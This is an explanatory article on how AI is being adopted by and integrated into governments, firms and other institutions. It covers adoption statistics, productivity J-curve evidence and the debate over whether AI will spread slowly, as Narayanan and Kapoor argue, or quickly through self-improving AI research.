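# How advanced AI would integrate with governments, industry and other institutions

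## What it means for an institution to adopt AI

Institutions are the lasting organisations and sets of rules that coordinate people, such as firms, government agencies, armed forces, courts and markets. Artificial intelligence (AI) in its present form reached most of them after late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can write, summarise, translate and produce computer code. Newer systems also work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps and operating other software. Researchers disagree about how quickly institutions will take up such systems and what the institutions will look like afterwards, partly because people use the word "adoption" for anything from a product launch to the rewriting of a ministry's procedures.

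Most accounts treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to it at the start of their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Such a technology seldom brings benefits immediately. It changes little unless institutions also spend on data, training and reorganisation, which is known as complementary investment.

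Whether anyone makes that investment depends on incentives. An incentive is anything that makes one choice better than another for the person choosing, such as money, promotion, re-election, a shorter working day or safety from blame. People in different posts have different incentives, so an agency's director may gain from a new system while its lawyers can only lose by it.

### Six terms and one benefits office

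Take an invented benefits office, where 200 caseworkers decide claims for housing support and write to the claimants.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. If a language model drafts correct letters for 950 of 1,000 old claim files in a developer's test, it has that capability even if nobody at the claims office has heard of it. *Deployment* means making a capability available in a product, as when the firm that supplies the office's case-management software adds a "draft reply" button. *Adoption* is a person's or an organisation's decision to use AI for some task. The two may decide at different times. A caseworker can start pasting files into a chatbot before the director has approved it, or the director can buy licences that nobody uses.

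*Diffusion* is the spread of adoption. It grows in breadth when 20 users become 150 and the office in the next town signs up, and in depth when those 150 also use the assistant to summarise medical evidence and check incomes.

*Integration* is the stage at which an organisation has changed its procedures, staffing or authority around AI. Our office redesigns its claim form so that software can read it, lets the system approve simple claims without a caseworker, and leaves 60 posts empty as people retire. A year later it lets the system refuse claims as well. This is *delegation*, which means handing a decision to a human or AI agent whose conduct the principal (here the office) can only partly observe. *Dependence* means that an organisation can no longer do its work at acceptable cost without a given AI system or supplier. The office discovers its dependence when the supplier doubles the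 price. It pays because the remaining 140 caseworkers cannot clear a week's claims by hand, and few of them remember the rules well enough to try.

The language model could have been the same one throughout. Moving from the drafting assistant to the automatic refusal changes who holds authority, and no test of the model would have detected that change. The steps also don't have to happen in the order listed. An office that has dismissed its typists can depend on a drafting tool without ever letting it decide claims.

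Doctors' use of AI is a good test of these terms. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discusses an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI. That majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both groups have adopted AI, but for such different tasks that a health ministry would learn almost nothing from being told, correctly, that doctors have adopted it.

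Neither figure shows integration. A clinic that closes its typing pool and relies on AI-written notes has integrated AI, and may come to depend on it, even though few people consider the task risky. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion and then makes up her own mind has not delegated anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep most doctors making their own decisions. This is plausible, though the survey is now two years old and chatbots have improved a good deal since.

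Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. He went straight from a prediction about AI's capability to a conclusion about staffing, which also depends on how AI is integrated into the work. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, contrasts his prediction with projections that the profession will grow for decades. The slides add that this growth does not seem to rest on any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI.

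### Two ways of dividing the path

Narayanan and Kapoor use four stages, which they adapt from the theory of how innovations spread. *Methods* are techniques, such as large language models, and the capabilities they bring. Researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *Products* are applications, such as a code editor with AI inside. They suit uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the tool. In *early adoption*, individuals start using the product, and researchers count them with surveys. *Adaptation* covers changes in organisations, business models, laws and norms, and its effects appear in economic indicators.

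A different constraint slows each stage. A model can pass the bar exam and still be of little use to a law firm, because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions and the model sometimes makes up facts. Early adoption moves only as fast as people learn. Adaptation often needs many parties to act together. The two authors cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks.

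Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. *Capability existence* comes when a system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that built it. *Operational deployment* comes when the capability has entered widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad effects. *Societal transformation onset* comes when AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at scale. The stages are meant for sorting forecasts. If a computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, they may both be right, because their forecasts concern different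 stages.

| Term | Narayanan and Kapoor | Sarma and colleagues | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Methods | Capability existence | The model drafts correct letters in a test |
| Deployment | Products | Operational deployment | The "draft reply" button appears |
| Adoption and diffusion | Early adoption | Operational deployment | A few caseworkers use it, then most |
| Integration | Adaptation | Operational deployment, then societal transformation once effects are measurable at scale | The system approves and refuses claims |
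| Dependence | No stage | No stage | The office cannot go back to deciding by hand |

The two schemes agree at the top of the table but differ in the middle. RAND's "operational deployment" covers both a feature that most users of a popular product ignore and an office that has rebuilt its procedures around AI. Narayanan and Kapoor insist on distinguishing these cases, writing that "deployment is not diffusion". Their best evidence is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the model for users automatically. The RAND scheme is enough for sorting forecasts, but anyone who studies institutions needs Narayanan and Kapoor's finer one, with dependence added.

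To gauge how long the gaps between stages might last, Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. They warn against applying that figure to AI, because cloud software reaches users almost at once and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But cloud distribution by itself shortens only the step from capability to deployment, and an institution still has to redesign paperwork such as claim forms.

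### What a model of integration contains

A model of integration has to explain why an institution moves from one stage to the next or stops, which a list of stages does not do. It needs five parts: actors, their incentives, the constraints on them, a mechanism, and an observable output.

In the benefits office, the actors are the director, the caseworkers, the supplier, the claimants and the minister who sets the budget. The minister judges the director by the backlog of claims, the caseworkers want to go home on time, and the supplier wants its contract renewed. The constraints, which hold whatever anyone wants, are a fixed budget, a twenty-year-old database and a law requiring a named official to sign every refusal. The mechanism is the causal chain from these incentives and constraints to behaviour. Because the backlog is growing, she cannot hire, and approvals need no signature, the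 director automates approvals and leaves refusals to people. The model's output is the share of approvals and the share of refusals handled each year without a caseworker. If offices under the same law and the same pressure automate refusals first, the model is wrong.

No event could count against the claim that "AI will transform public services." Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has nearly the same problem. Its core is that a long causal chain separates gains in capability from effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They concede that many readers find this almost tautological. Narayanan's slides include the part of the thesis that could prove false, which is that the transformative effects will take decades.

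### What adoption figures count

In the month after the button appeared, all 200 caseworkers in the office had a licence. Of these, 120 had pressed the button at least once, and those 120 spent an hour of each 40-hour week with the tool. Adoption was therefore 100% measured by licences, 60% measured by asking workers whether they had used AI, and 1.5% measured by working hours. A survey of organisations would record one "yes", and a list of AI use cases would gain one line.

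Published figures vary in the same way, and counts of users are the most impressive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, puts the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor object that social networks start slowly because they are useless without other members, that Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription, and that two months is too short for anyone to change how they work. They also point out that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. The newer count weakens that last point, but their point about working habits still holds.

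Surveys of workers and counts of the population give different adoption rates, even within one country. Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* reports two Microsoft figures for 2026. Based on usage data, 49.9% of people aged 15 to 64 in Ireland use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In a survey of Irish workers, 63% said they use AI tools at work, but only 40% said they had received enough training or guidance.

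The share of people who use AI can be much larger than the share of work hours in which they use it. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He translates this into a gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so he is in effect assuming that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. These numbers are more than a year old, and the share of hours has probably risen since.

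Organisations readily say that they use AI. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026), an account of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports that 88% of surveyed organisations use AI, but that the use of agents remains in single digits in most business functions. The US Census Bureau also asks firms a yes-or-no question about AI use. US federal agencies publish an inventory of their AI use cases, in which one entry may be a trial with ten staff or a system that handles every claim.

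The Exame article also states that generative AI has reached about 53% of the world's population, but this figure must measure something different from the article's country figures, which are 28.3% for the United States, 64% for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 61% for Singapore. The country figures match a Microsoft series in which only the UAE and Singapore exceeded 50%, and both are too small to raise the world average to 53%. Microsoft's own world figure for the same period was 16.3%.

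### Adoption by country

That series covers 147 economies and is the most useful one for comparing them. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines the measure as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. The company estimates this share from anonymised data on the use of its own platforms, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population. The second-quarter figures below come from press accounts of the next edition. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* is the source for most countries, ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* for South Korea, and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) for the world and its two halves.

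| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI (%) | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Ireland | 44.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Norway | 46.4 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Germany | 28.6 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
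| Italy | 27.8 | 30.2 | 31.4 |
| Global North | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

A country can lead in AI capability without leading in diffusion. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation, yet the country ranks 21st in use. Capability and diffusion are still connected, as South Korea shows. Microsoft links South Korea's rise in late 2025 to the release of GPT-5, which handled Korean much better than earlier models. The timing fits, though it cannot rule out other causes.

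Newer adoption figures from poorer regions are higher than Bengio and colleagues' estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives second-quarter rates of 25.9% for Colombia, 21.4% for Mexico and 20.2% for Brazil, and IT-Online gives a first-quarter rate of 23.1% for South Africa. These countries are among the better-connected economies in their regions, so adoption may still be below 10% in many of their neighbours.

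Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the series has thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. ETN reports that Microsoft does not yet count some new AI services and expects China's rate in particular to rise when it does. The measure counts people who used a product, so it cannot distinguish a student with a homework question from a ministry that has reorganised around AI.

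The UAE ranks first in the table. The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026) reports that 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, and that the federal government wants AI agents to deliver half of its services within two years. Giving employees access to Copilot is deployment, but reaching the federal target would almost certainly require integration. The national rate of 73.3% does not measure how far the ministries have progressed with integration.

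## Why firms gain slowly from AI they already use

A firm can give every employee an AI assistant within weeks and still have the same output per worker two years later. Economists attribute part of this delay to complementary investments such as training and reorganisation. Firms make these investments early, and official statistics mostly miss the assets they create. Bottlenecks account for another part, because AI speeds up some steps of a process while the rest take as long as before.

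### The productivity J-curve

A firm that buys a server records an asset in its accounts, but if it spends the same amount teaching its staff a new procedure, it records only a cost, even if the procedure outlasts the server. Economists call the procedure an intangible asset.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how such assets distort productivity statistics. One of their examples is a company that reorganises around machine learning and wants its customers to order online:

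1. The company puts staff to work on ordering software, new routines and teaching customers to use them. It pays these people as before but produces less for sale than it could have.
2. Statisticians count the wages and equipment as inputs and the goods sold as output. They leave out the new routines, so measured productivity falls.
3. The routines start to work. The company sells more with the same staff and equipment, and measured productivity rises above its true level because nobody counts the routines as an input.
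4. Eventually the company invests only enough to maintain what it has built, and the error disappears.

Over the years, measured total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

The three economists also derive the size of the error. For a single type of investment it is

*true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × i × (g_I − g_K)*

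Here *m* is the market value a firm gains for each dollar of recorded investment, so *m* − 1 represents the hidden investment and adjustment costs that accompany that dollar. Recorded investment's share of output is *i*, while *g_I* and *g_K* are the growth rates of investment and the existing capital stock. If *m* is 3, *i* is 2%, investment grows by 30% a year and the stock grows by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 15%, measured productivity growth is too high by 0.4 points.

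In this model, the dip occurs because the company is making something that nobody counts, not because it has got worse at its work. Real reorganisations also disrupt work, and people produce less for a while as they learn a new system. The accounts look much the same whether the cause is uncounted work, disruption or wasted money, so a dip supports the theory only if a rise follows.

After adding the intangibles that go with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 version of the paper, they described the effects of AI itself as "small but growing". They infer *m* from the gap between a firm's market value, which depends on its share price, and the assets on its books. But investors can push up a share price for other reasons. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues,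 2026) mentions Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rebrand itself as NewBird AI. The share-price method would count that rise as a large and sudden increase in the company's intangible capital.

### Electric motors in old factories

The standard historical case is the electrification of American factories, which *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared with the slow returns from computers. Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery (Devine, 1983). Electric motors supplied less than 5%, according to David's work as cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on his article. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, such motors supplied about 78%.

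Electrifying a factory involved more than installing motors. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners often just added electric motors to this equipment. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" left the building and the order of work much as they were.

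"Unit drive" gave every machine its own electric motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant. Most of the benefit came from these changes, which required a new or rebuilt factory. Owners whose old plants still ran well had little reason to pay for one. Electricity also remained fairly expensive until rates fell between 1914 and 1917.

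For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to inputs of labour and capital. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Electrification is good evidence for complementary investment, but weaker evidence for the dip in the J-curve. Productivity growth was slow for three decades, but that alone doesn't show how much of the slowness came from firms investing in assets that went uncounted. David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation of the productivity surge in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept their workers longer, which suited factories where one careless worker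 could hold up the line. The delay in gains from electrification depended on the price of electricity, wages and how willing firms were to build, so its length can't be used to predict the delay for AI.

Many firms are probably still at the group-drive stage with AI. They have given staff a chatbot but kept the same forms, meetings and approvals.

### Why a faster step may not mean a faster process

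The bottleneck argument needs no hidden assets, only a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole process then becomes faster by

*speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)*

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a software company needs 100 hours of work for each release, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. Here *p* is 0.4. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the 40 hours shrink to 8 and the release takes 68 hours, so the company works about 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the release would still need 60 hours, so the company could work at most about 1.67 times as fast unless the other steps also took less time.

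Each improvement in the model used for the same task therefore adds less to the overall speed-up. Doubling *s* from 5 to 10 raises the overall speed-up only from 1.47 to 1.56. If the company redesigns its testing so that AI speeds up 60% of the work fivefold, the overall speed-up reaches 1.92. Raising *p* usually means changing who does what and in which order, which is a form of complementary investment.

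The formula treats the other 60 hours as fixed, but they can grow, since more code means more for people to review, or shrink, particularly if advanced AI can take over the reorganising too. It also assumes that the company wants to turn all the time it saves into more releases.

In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If 180% more activity means coding at 2.8 times the former speed, the formula gives a 30% gain in releases when *p* is about 0.36. This is a rough calculation, because 180% is the top of their range and more coding activity need not mean proportionately fewer hours per release. Still, a *p* of about a third is believable for a trade in which people also plan, test and review. The study also found no corresponding rise in downloads, which suggests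 a bottleneck outside the firm as well, since users have limited time for new software.

### Evidence from large firms

Yu and colleagues estimated how far 510 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American firms, had integrated AI. They used the companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings should contain less hype than press releases because the law forbids false statements in them. The researchers extracted the paragraphs about AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5 for each year from 2016 to 2025. A score of 1 means no evidence of current use, 3 means AI in specific products or processes, 4 means use in production with explicit financial expectations, and 5 means that AI is central to the company's strategy and embedded across its operations.

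In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, up from a combined 5% in 2022. Among software companies, 70% were at the top level, while about 85% of banks scored 3 and none scored 5. The 11% figure is far below the 88% of surveyed organisations that use AI according to Stanford's AI Index, but it comes much closer to measuring integration.

The researchers then compared each company's finances at different scores and found that profits followed a J-shaped curve. Among companies outside the technology sector, net profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower at level 3 than at level 1, but 12.6 points higher at level 5. I would not rely on this result, though it looks like strong support for the theory.

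The dip stops being statistically significant once the researchers compare companies with others in the same sector and year. The high profits at level 5 remain significant, but they are based on only 19 companies outside technology. Yu and colleagues say that these are correlations, which could arise because companies with rising profits can better afford AI. The scores are also noisy. The restaurant chain Chipotle scores 4 for 2018 and 1 for every year from 2020 to 2024, while Apple scores 1 throughout. The method relies on changes in each company's score, so a change in how its lawyers describe AI can be mistaken for a change in how the company works.

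The theory is also about productivity, not profit margins. Yu and colleagues found that revenue per employee, a crude measure of productivity, was about 4% lower at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1 for companies outside technology. At level 5 it was about the same as at level 1. This fits the dip and recovery of a J-curve, but not the later rise above the starting point. Reorganisation costs could explain the dip, or weaker companies may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

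They found that companies that use more AI do not generally spend more on capital equipment relative to revenue, apart from a handful of technology giants. This fits the theory rather well, because most companies rent AI as a service and pay engineers to fit it into their operations, so the spending lowers profits at once and adds little to recorded assets.

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. They measured use in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. Use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers, which suggests that changes affecting all customers, perhaps in the product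 itself, contributed to the growth, along with each organisation's own learning.

Their worker data cover 1,764 organisations and about 17 million messages, six months after each organisation signed up. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer. So the heaviest users seldom have the authority to redesign a procedure. The most common uses were writing, technical work and communication, all of which a person can do with AI without anyone else changing how they work.

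The study does not measure output or productivity, so the sevenfold growth in tokens could have come with large gains or none. All its authors work for OpenAI or took part as paid contractors, and only OpenAI holds the underlying data.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, covers profits, though the survey relies on what managers report and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said that they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. This pattern is consistent with the J-curve while firms are still investing, but it would also appear if agents add little to profits. If the J-curve is right, the firms that scaled agents first should begin to report gains in the next few years.

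### Firms built around AI from the start

If reorganisation causes much of the delay, firms with little to reorganise should gain sooner. Many of the technology companies in Yu and colleagues' sample already had the data systems and engineers that AI needs, and the group's profit margins show no dip. Margins were about 3 to 4 points higher at levels 2 to 4 than at level 1, although of these only the level 3 result is statistically significant. At level 5 they were about 5 points higher than at level 1. This fits the theory's prediction for the early stages, but it is only a partial test because most of these companies are decades old and had products to sell before they used AI.

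Startups that organise themselves around AI from their first day have no old structure to dismantle. Kim and Koning (2026), whose work Chatterji and colleagues cite, found that these startups are smaller and flatter than comparable firms and employ a larger share of engineers. AI can therefore go with a different kind of organisation, but the finding doesn't show that this organisation is more productive, since a startup may be small simply because it has few customers.

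Startups also have to make their own investments. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that AI may make a prototype cheap immediately, but the founder still has to test demand, make the product reliable, get approvals and find customers. Hardly any of this work appears as an asset in the accounts. A startup therefore goes through its own dip, when it pays for this work but sells almost nothing, though it avoids the cost of running an old system alongside a new one. Other organisations can also slow it down. For example, a startup that writes medical software in a week may wait a year for a hospital's purchasing department.

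Competition from such firms could push older ones through the J-curve faster. Factory owners kept their steam-age plants because replacing them did not pay, but a rival with lower costs can make replacement worthwhile. New rivals seem to be appearing. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a firm. Yu and colleagues suggest that large companies, especially in technology, adopt AI partly to defend their market position.

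So far, though, the pressure is hard to see in employment figures. Esposito and Zhang examined US job flows up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models, at either new or existing firms. Their model predicts this result when adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Both are affiliated with micro1, an AI company.

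Among US listed companies, the median ChatGPT Enterprise customer had 2,934 employees, against 424 for other firms, and customers had generally invested more in research and organisation beforehand. These early adopters don't look like firms under severe pressure from startups, and may be the firms that find reorganisation easiest. However, the comparison leaves out private companies, so it is weak evidence of how startups affect their competitors.

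The record for computing is longer, and it shows that new firms grew while many older ones shrank. Esposito and Zhang report that US firms founded in 1978 or later employed 45.7 million people by 1998, about 42% of the total, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. Some of this would have happened without computers, through ordinary turnover. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms declined in the early 1980s, but the estimates for 1998 are too imprecise to establish that new firms made up for the decline.

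On this evidence, competition is more likely to shorten the J-curve for the economy than for any particular older firm. Productivity across an industry can rise because customers move to new firms, even if the old ones never finish reorganising. An established firm that is losing customers has a stronger reason to reorganise quickly, but less money to spend on training and new procedures before they bring returns.

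## Whether institutions will slow the spread of advanced AI

Firms that are slow to adopt AI can lose customers to faster rivals, but hospitals, courts and tax offices seldom face that pressure. Even the fastest firm has to obey the law and wait for its staff to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's transformative effects will happen over decades because of such limits. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. *AI 2027*, a forecast published two weeks earlier, instead describes a company that uses AI systems as researchers to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a few years.

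### The argument and its premises

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the essay as a worldview and don't set it out as a proof, but their case about speed comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes society when people use it. A gain in capability has no effect until someone turns it into a product and others adopt it.
2. Each stage between a new method and a reorganised institution has its own speed limit.
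3. Better capability does not lift the limits that come from law, human learning and organisation.
4. The transformation will therefore take decades, even if capability continues to improve quickly.

Because of that "even if", news about models hardly affects the conclusion. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people. But the two authors wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a weak model does not support their view and a breakthrough would not undermine it.

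Their best evidence for limits on how fast AI spreads comes from decisions that can badly hurt people. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend or whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. They attribute this lag mainly to safety, since a complex model can fail in ways its testers did not foresee.

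Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. However, the list of 50 covers only software that scores people. A court that distrusts a new model for bail decisions may still let its clerks use one to draft letters.

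Products that have to learn from real use also take longer to develop. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed about three hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because every round involved real roads and real accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many agents to develop more like the cars. Much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so an agent may have to learn it on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation.

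All three premises could be true and the transformation could still take eight years, because they imply a delay without establishing its length. The estimate of "decades" comes from earlier technologies, above all electrification, and the delay in electrification depended on wages and electricity prices in the early twentieth century.

### Whether AI can remove the obstacles itself

In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay published in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to the job. Firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. In the benefits office, an agent that could work through the twenty-year-old database screen by screen, as a caseworker does, would not need a new claim form. It might also learn the unwritten rules from old files and emails, write the software that connects one system to another, and answer the staff's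 questions about all of it. Much of the complementary investment would then be cheap.

Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers, mainly because of reliability. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the agent never notices them, it completes the whole task correctly in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of attempts. An office that cannot tell which 18% went wrong has to check every attempt. But an agent that finds and corrects its own mistakes would succeed more often, so this objection depends on a weakness that developers are working hard to remove.

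Legal limits are harder for AI to remove. The benefits office needs a named official to sign every refusal, and that rule still applies when the model improves. Narayanan and Kapoor say that whether AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people, which they think it should not. Their third premise is therefore much stronger for law than for learning and organisation. Training staff and rewriting procedures consist largely of reading, explaining and programming, which language models already do.

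Suppliers can also pay to shorten the delay. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere to help them fit its models into their operations. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI companies have accepted the need for slow, practical work on adoption. It also suggests that money can speed up adoption, because a rich supplier can make some of the complementary investment for its customers.

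Newman's other objection is that small startups, countries with few rules, and companies that ignore the law, as Uber ignored taxi regulations, may adopt AI quickly and outcompete everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that liability and regulation also encourage caution. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators then introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. This supports their view that governments can regulate new uses, but it is poor evidence that caution comes before adoption, since traders had automated before these curbs existed.

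Their better reply is that adopting AI is not the same as benefiting from it. They argue that in law and scientific research, competition can turn AI's productivity gains into an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit quickly adopt AI and use it to file twice as many documents, they are no closer to a judgment. Competition can therefore speed up adoption more than it speeds up the transformation.

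The thesis is partly a forecast and partly advice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to it "and should be". Newman reduces their position to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep humans in charge. If institutions drop human supervision because it costs too much, the forecast will have been wrong, even if the advice is still good.

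### Research inside AI companies

The obstacles are weaker inside an AI company. Its engineers build the tool and use it themselves, they can tolerate many failed experiments, and they need few outside permissions. AI could speed up AI research, and the resulting AI could speed it up again, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. Capability could then rise enormously while hospitals are still writing their rules for buying AI.

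Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats the self-improvement loop as a central point of disagreement in his response, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he was surprised that they barely mention it. They say they left it out because a better technical design cannot overcome the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. They also expect bottlenecks within research, such as the cost of computing, collecting data from people, and researchers' tendency to crowd around the same ideas, which Narayanan's slides call "herding". But they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

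*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Cotra describes a future in which companies use AI almost entirely for research towards superintelligence, so that most of its effects on the world arrive late and close together. Narayanan predicts instead that the effects outside the companies will be gradual, whatever happens inside them.

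Cotra thinks the two of them are asking different questions. The most conservative adopters, perhaps in medicine or law, determine when AI will have replaced the last human worker, but they have no influence over where the first explosive consequences appear. A hospital can take thirty years to reorganise without delaying an AI company's research. She does not dispute most of the speed limits, but she denies that they protect the rest of society in the meantime.

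Replying in May 2026 to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about risks, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on governments investing in defences. Slow adoption could even make matters worse if the institutions that need defending are slow to adopt AI.

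Alexander also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will surpass trained people by a wide margin at relatively few real-world tasks. They expect no such margin in forecasting geopolitical events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so nobody should assume that people are close to the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they mean trained people using tools, including AI, and that teams of such people already forecast nearly as well as is possible.

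A firm whose AI forecast far better than its rivals' forecasters would have an enormous advantage, which would push the others to adopt similar AI quickly. However, if human ability includes whatever people can do with AI, a better model raises the scores of both the AI and the people it is compared with. AI could then clearly win only where the human partner adds nothing or gets in the way.

### What would count as evidence against each view

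One reader of *AI as Normal Technology* asked Narayanan and Kapoor what could refute their thesis if slow and fast diffusion, and small and large harms, all count as normal. The complaint is fair when applied to their causal framework, which is almost tautological, and they also say that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, adds that Narayanan and Kapoor claim only to state a worldview but then defend particular propositions.

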